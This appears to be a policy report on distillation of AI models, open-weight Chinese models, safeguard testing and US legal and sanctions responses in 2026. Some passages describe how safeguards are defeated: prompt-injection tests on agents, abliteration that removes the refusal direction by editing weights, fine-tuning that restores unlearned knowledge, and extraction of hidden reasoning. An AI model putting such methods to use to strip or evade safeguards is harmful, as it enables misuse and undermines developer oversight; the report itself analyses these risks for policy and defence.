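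CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against attacks that hide instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. None of the 31 public attacks it tried succeeded, but newly developed attacks worked more often on GLM-5.2 than on the US models.

These results don't show that distillation caused the weak safeguards. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, yet its GLM-5.2 was probably harder to misuse than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The amount of refusal training a developer adds at the end affects a model's safeguards at least as much as the source of its skills does.

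K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, scoring 32% on the attack-development test, compared with 24%, and getting further in the simulated break-in. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so most real networks would be harder for K3 to attack.

### How safeguards hold up after release

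CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals only with prompts. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals, so CAISI called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

One method, abliteration, needs very little training data. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) explains that refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. A user can find this direction by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer use it. An article in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) reports an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on models altered this way, based on a benchmark of terrorism-related requests.

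Refusal training is the easiest safeguard to undo because it leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from a finished model. But in many published tests, a short round of fine-tuning brought much of it back, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden it.

Filtering dangerous texts out of the pretraining data has lasted longer. In a 2025 experiment by the research group EleutherAI and AISI, models of about 7 billion parameters trained without certain biology texts resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, fine-tuning on that much text takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nine hours on one H100. An attacker would therefore have to find a lot of good text but would spend almost nothing on computing.

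Filtering has other limits. A user can paste the missing facts into a prompt, or let the model search for them. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Only the developer that pretrains the base model can filter its pretraining data.

Distillation may offer a partial fix for unlearning. Researchers distilled a model that had gone through unlearning into a fresh one and found the missing knowledge harder to restore in the student. The student had learned only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer showed that knowledge. Distillation can also drop a teacher's refusals for much the same reason, if the developer never collects examples of them.

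A closed model's safeguards are far from perfect. Anthropic found that a group it linked to Russian espionage had used Claude while targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals also used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks. But Anthropic could close the accounts, tell the authorities and improve its classifiers. If the attackers had run K3 on their own servers, no AI company would have seen what they were doing.

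### What defenders and researchers gain from open weights

AISI warns that releasing a dangerous model is irreversible, but it also describes benefits of open weights, including privacy and control. Hugging Face's staff relied on both when they turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to analyse an intrusion.

Open models are also cheap to use. One long attempt at AISI's simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but a small company could afford to run it against its own network every night. Attackers pay the same low price, so it helps whichever side makes better use of the model.

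Outside researchers depend heavily on access to model weights. Nief and colleagues worked with open models partly because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. They traced subliminal learning to particular words by switching off the trained add-on at those words, which nobody can do through an ordinary API. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Zhipu for access.

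This is a strong case for publishing most models. It is weaker for a model that is far better at attacking computers than any already available, because researchers can study many of the same questions on a less capable model, while attackers gain the most from the extra capability. Governments could also give vetted defenders access to a closed model, though Hugging Face's experience shows that this access has to be in place before an attack.

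### What training-compute thresholds miss

Some laws use training compute as a first sign that a model might be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

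California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so Zhipu would be exempt from this additional requirement even if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

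Both laws count fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but that makes little difference to a distilled model:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Over the EU line? | Over California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K3, if it also trained on a trillion distilled tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
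| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

K2 Thinking came within 5 points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index but is below both compute thresholds. K3 scored 8 points above GPT-5 and may have used less than a third of the compute, based on the same rough estimates for the two models as before.

The EU's count is broader than California's in one respect. The AI Act's preamble includes compute spent on generating synthetic data, which California's definition doesn't mention. Read literally, the EU rule would add the compute that a teacher model used to write the student's training text. Suppose the teacher has 200 billion active parameters and processes a trillion tokens:

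2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is only 4% of the EU threshold. K2 Thinking, which has 32 billion active parameters, would need about 10 trillion such tokens to cross it, even counting the compute for training on them. The highest estimate for Alibaba's three-month collection from Claude is 3.8 trillion tokens. A distiller also wouldn't know the size of a closed teacher model, and one that used fraudulent accounts is unlikely to declare the tokens.

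Neither law counts the compute used to train the teacher model, although most of the copied ability came from that training. But if they did, even a tiny model that had learned only arithmetic from GPT-5 would count as a frontier model.

New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. But fine-tuning a model of K3's size on a trillion tokens would take about 430,000 H100-hours, which would cost less than $1 million at $2 an hour. Such a rule works only if the cost of the base model counts too. Testing what the finished model can do would avoid the problem, but regulators would first need a way to decide which of the many new models to test.

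### How long an agreed limit would last

Large training runs are a natural subject for an agreement between the United States and China because they need big data centres, which each country might be able to detect. Suppose both governments agreed to ban laboratories from training any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Even if everyone complied and there were no larger model to distil, the limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If developers get three times as much from each FLOP every year, as in the earlier example of effective compute, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years.

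Distillation becomes a problem for an agreement that limits the size of training runs if the agreement allows larger runs after safety tests, or if somebody breaks it. Once the resulting model is on sale, laboratories in both countries can copy some of its abilities with training runs below the limit. If one of them publishes the weights of its copy, people who never signed the agreement get those abilities too. The limit has then delayed their access only by the time between the first model's release and the copy's.

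The capability gap gives a rough estimate of that time. AISI gave models five attempts at each of its 70 hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the longer simulated break-in, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the overall gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights adds little to this, since Moonshot posted K3's weights 11 days after announcing it.

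Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable planning figure, but the gap could be longer after a sudden advance. AISI found unusually large jumps in hacking ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, and warned that the earlier gap can't be used to predict when open models will match them. scaling01 projects a gap of almost nine months in general ability, which would mean a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview in January 2027. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for biology.

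A narrow skill could spread faster, because a distiller needs only a few thousand good examples to copy one. A developer can slow this by keeping the model from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are available only to selected users. An agreement that limited access to dangerous models as well as their training would therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities longer than a limit on training alone.

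AISI calls the interval preparation time for defenders. In a few months, companies with access to the best closed models can find and repair many flaws in widely used software. That is often too little time to replace old equipment in hospitals and factories. It is also too little to develop and stockpile most medical defences against a biological attack, so for biology the time is better spent deciding whether anyone should publish such a model.

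The two governments could also use the interval to test models without exchanging weights or trade secrets. If American testers found a dangerous ability in a closed model, they could tell their Chinese counterparts what to look for in the next open one. Outsiders can already do some of this testing through an API. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026, when only Moonshot had the weights. They reported that K3's safeguards had not prevented offensive hacking, and Moonshot released the weights four days later as planned.

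## Laws and sanctions aimed at models instead of chips

Six days before Moonshot posted K3's weights, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The US government has several ways to act against models and the companies that make them, but Congress wrote most of the relevant laws for exported goods, stolen documents or computer break-ins. Published weights and paid-for model outputs fit none of these categories well.

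| Measure | What it reaches | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 export rule | Transfers of closed weights abroad | Withdrawn |
| June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Any use by foreign nationals, including through an API | Lifted after 18 days |
| Contract, trade-secret and hacking law | Collecting answers against the provider's rules | In force, largely untested on distillation |
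| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Foreign distillers | Through committee, not law |
| Entity List | What suppliers may send to a named company | Zhipu listed; DeepSeek's listing on hold |
| Treasury sanctions | Money and business dealings | Threatened over distillation, used over stolen files |
| DeepSeek removal order | Use by civilian federal agencies | In force |

### Export controls on weights and on access

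The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It did not cover published weights, and it exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one.

The rule would have done little about either channel to China. American companies did not want to send their best weights there, and the rule did not cover distillation because an API's answers contain no weights. The threshold was also so high that even GPT-5 is below it, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. The Trump administration has since withdrawn the rule.

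A future rule could cover open weights too, but American developers would probably challenge it in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The argument is weaker for weights because nobody writes or reads them to communicate ideas. The rule would also stop only American releases, and the best open models are now Chinese.

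In a much broader move on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export", so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

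The government was concerned about misuse, not distillation. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute.

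On 30 June the department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available to users worldwide again the next day.

The order stopped new distillation of Fable for 18 days because nobody could use the model. A permanent version would have to restore access for Americans, and Anthropic would then need to check every customer's nationality. Distillers could evade those checks with the same rented identities that already defeat some of Anthropic's existing ones. The legal basis is also uncertain, since a person who sends Claude a question never receives the model itself. The government withdrew the order before a court could rule on whether an answer from a hosted model counts as an export.

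Mythos 5 came back on narrower terms. The government cleared it for US organisations, and Anthropic promised to coordinate with officials before offering it to more US and foreign partners. For the most capable models, this kind of limited release probably protects better against distillation than a nationality rule does, because the provider can investigate each customer before granting access.

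### Claims over a model's answers

A provider can also sue. In a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, Sokhansanj examined the possible claims and found most of them weak.

Copyright protects a model's software, but a distiller never sees that software. Copyright does not protect the model's answers unless a person contributed enough to count as an author, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers any rights that exist in the answers. Patents are also a poor fit, because training on a model's text doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

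Trade-secret law is more promising, but it requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and that is hard to argue when anyone with an account can buy the answers. The most helpful precedent for providers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes, even though the public could look up quotes one at a time. But those quotes came from a company's private database, and the case also involved allegations of copied code, so Sokhansanj doubts that it extends to distillation.

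He thought the case would be different if distillers were getting models' full private reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they were. Two months later OpenAI described a campaign that had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning. A provider that encrypts its reasoning traces and limits accounts that try to extract them is clearly making an effort to keep them secret. A trade-secret claim over reasoning therefore looks stronger now than when he wrote, but a claim over ordinary answers is still as weak.

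Breach of contract is easier to show, since US providers' terms forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a laboratory that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. A laboratory that opened accounts under false names has no intention of appearing in a US court, and even a provider that won would have trouble collecting damages in China.

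The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may apply to some distillers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database and had only misused it. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers is in a similar position.

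Sokhansanj compares a distiller who returns under a false name after a ban to the defendants in *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Prosecutors could use the same reasoning against people who run pools of fraudulent accounts. They would have a better chance of arresting resellers and account suppliers in countries that extradite to the United States than of arresting engineers in Beijing.

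### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 8283, would give the government powers written specifically for distillation. It proposes sanctions and a public list of foreign "model extraction" attackers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 15 November 2026) still urged Congress to pass it, arguing that it would give the United States time to develop its own models safely. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

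Critics object mainly to how the bill defines the offence. Ho (何, 2026) writes in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that the definition relies too heavily on whether someone broke a provider's terms of service. Private companies write those terms and can change them at any time, which could change who risks federal sanctions. The critics want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

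Moonshot's alleged use of thousands of fraudulent accounts would meet either definition. A foreign university group that trained a small model on 6,000 answers from its own properly registered account might break the terms but would not have committed fraud. SenseTime's purchase of other people's conversations is the hardest case, because the company may have neither accepted the terms nor opened a false account. A law meant to stop that trade would also need to cover the sale of the data.

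Ho also reports that critics worry the list could rest on AI companies' accusations without independent checks. They want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names. The request is reasonable because Anthropic has not released its logs and the agencies' list of DeepSeek's teacher models includes some released after the stated period.

A smaller bipartisan bill from October would have the government develop guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to work on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It could help smaller providers that can't afford detection teams like Anthropic's.

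Sokhansanj wants Congress to give companies more legal protection when they share information about distillers. Antitrust law makes competitors wary of discussing which customers to turn away. An existing exemption for cybersecurity information might cover some of these exchanges, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 when he wrote.

### The Entity List and financial sanctions

The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a named company. It does not stop Americans from downloading a listed laboratory's published weights, because a download exports nothing to the laboratory. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report, therefore overstates the reach of a listing when it says that one would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. Suppliers already need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies, so a listing would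 mainly extend the restrictions to more ordinary equipment, parts and software.

Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and its models have kept improving. A joint report by two House committees cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). The listing may have made Zhipu's work slower or more expensive, but it didn't keep the company far from the frontier.

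In June 2026 a panel of US agencies approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any open-model developer over distillation, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

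Treasury sanctions can do more damage because they affect a company's finances. In their strongest form, they freeze its property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Foreign banks often comply too, because they need access to dollars. A data centre in Malaysia might then refuse to rent Moonshot any chips, even a cluster small enough to avoid the November rule. Losing computing power could therefore be the most serious effect of sanctions imposed for distillation.

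In a related case, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October 2026 for their connection to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied over 2,000 pages of confidential files, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The targets were his start-up, the investment firm MiraclePlus, and three of the firm's funds and related businesses. Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC Update, Part 1* (2026) reproduces the terms, which block the entities' property and prohibit all transactions with them except the import of goods.

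Those sanctions rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers trade-secret theft. The Act applies much more clearly to an employee who copies internal files than to a customer who collects a model's answers. Sokhansanj warns that if officials stretch it to cover distillation, the same broad definition may spread to private lawsuits and give AI companies new rights over text they did not write.

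The president could instead use general emergency powers, which apply even if no secret was stolen. But the law that grants those powers exempts "information or informational materials". Two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked parts of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. A developer could make the untested argument that published weights are information too.

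Sanctions would still affect a laboratory's paid services and some of its open models. The House committees found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. If the Treasury had sanctioned that developer, an American cloud company could not legally sign such an agreement. It would have to stop offering the model or break the licence, while a small company running its own copy could keep using it.

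### Keeping Chinese models out of American systems

The United States has restricted Chinese models mainly through government purchasing. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, but it didn't publish the order until October. The ban extends to outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" (official notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems*, 2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

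A government can enforce a purchasing ban more easily than most other measures, because it is the customer and can refuse to pay. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that outside products are hard to track. Suppose a contractor builds a help desk on the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. The wording of the DHS order seems to cover this product, even though the base model is American and the product may have an American name. The contractor may not know where the model came from, especially if it downloaded a version that someone else modified. The order also names only DeepSeek, so it does not stop an agency from switching to Qwen or Kimi.

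Officials have also considered security warnings. These are inexpensive to issue and leave the decision to the user, but they need to distinguish between two risks. Companies that use DeepSeek's app or API send their data to DeepSeek. Running the weights on their own servers avoids this, but the model might still write insecure code or follow instructions hidden in an email. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 against hidden instructions are useful because they measure a risk that remains when the user controls the server.

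Congress could go further and make cloud companies liable for harm done with the Chinese models they host. This would affect the largest models most. Few users can afford the hardware to run a model like K3, so most depend on a host, while the smallest Qwen models run on an ordinary laptop.

The drawback of liability is that it could drive out responsible American hosts, which can watch for criminal use and close accounts. Some of their customers would then move to foreign hosts that don't monitor anything. A narrower law could make a host liable only if it ignored clear signs of abuse.

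### Why a ban at home cannot recall a published file

The House committees compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion helping American networks replace. Anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committees say that tracing those copies is far harder than locating equipment and that replacing one can take months.

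US law doesn't apply to a copy of a model on a server in Singapore, and American officials can't see a copy on a private machine in Ohio. The people of most concern are also the least likely to obey. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, but that restriction could not stop criminals from running the weights on their own machines.

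A ban could still change what law-abiding companies do. Large businesses would stop using Chinese models openly because their auditors and customers would ask about them, and Chinese developers would lose American revenue from their APIs. The effect would also grow over time, because a company that illegally kept a copy of K3, which is frontier-class today, would have an outdated model in a year or two unless it also broke the ban to download each successor.

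American developers would bear much of the burden, however. Many have built products on Qwen, and some American open models are based on Chinese ones. To comply fully, a company would have to replace the Chinese model and anything derived from it. The House committees' first group of recommendations is "Build the American Alternative", and their second is about finding out which models are already running.

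### The American dispute

Fedasiuk reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. The investor Bill Gurley has argued that requiring licenses for open models because they are seen as dangerous goes against free-market principles. Smaller software companies have a more practical concern, because cheap models let them build products they couldn't otherwise afford to develop.

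Huang's company sells chips to people who run open models, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. The case for competition is still good where a Chinese laboratory has done its own work, but it is weaker where the laboratory used fraudulent accounts, because a low price may then partly reflect training costs that an American company paid.

Hansen supports the Model Theft Act and Entity List designations. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chips, and the Just Security article on distillation campaigns argued for sanctions on the laboratories responsible. Supporters of these measures point out that a distiller now risks little more than losing some accounts, which it can replace within hours. A serious penalty might deter distillers. But if distillation is worth only weeks or a few months of progress, as the evidence from autumn 2026 suggests, even a sanction that stopped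 it completely would produce only a modest gain.

Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj want to punish fraudulent access to models without restricting distillation itself. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can use a model's answers as training data, and that it would protect two or three leading companies while harming everyone else. American companies also distil each other's models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who accused Moonshot of copying Fable, has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of open-model development.

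Another advantage of targeting fraud is that the government could prove it more easily. Providers hold records of false identities, shared payment methods and accounts that return after a ban. To punish a company for building a model on stolen answers, officials would have to show what the model was trained on, and the public evidence for this is weak for R1 and K3.

The approach doesn't clearly reach a laboratory that buys conversations from someone else, and a penalty for fraud cannot remove skills from a model that is already public. Sokhansanj would accept stronger measures if the evidence supported them, but he wants CAISI to first study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether open models already offer the same help.

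### China's response

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, which it is, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly lets others distil that model. But American providers also accuse Chinese laboratories of using false identities and evading bans, and that defence doesn't address those accusations.

China's commerce ministry objected on 21 October 2026 to both the DeepSeek order and the trade-secret sanctions. It said the United States was overstretching national security to suppress Chinese companies, and it attributed their progress to long-term research, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry called on Washington to revoke the measures and make good use of the two countries' dialogue on AI, and threatened to take "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies.

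China has several ways to carry out that threat. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows the government to punish people who help impose foreign sanctions, and allows Chinese companies to sue those who comply with them. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. OpenAI and Anthropic sell nothing in mainland China and have little to lose there, so retaliation would mostly fall on other American businesses. Sanctioning a major laboratory is therefore a much bigger decision for Washington than banning DeepSeek in its own offices.

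The Chinese government also has the most direct control over future Chinese weights, because it can stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K4, while the United States can restrict what Americans do with the model once it is published. The export controls China proposed in October could block such releases if officials applied them strictly. That would keep new Chinese models from American companies more effectively than a US ban, although the K3 files already in circulation would remain available.
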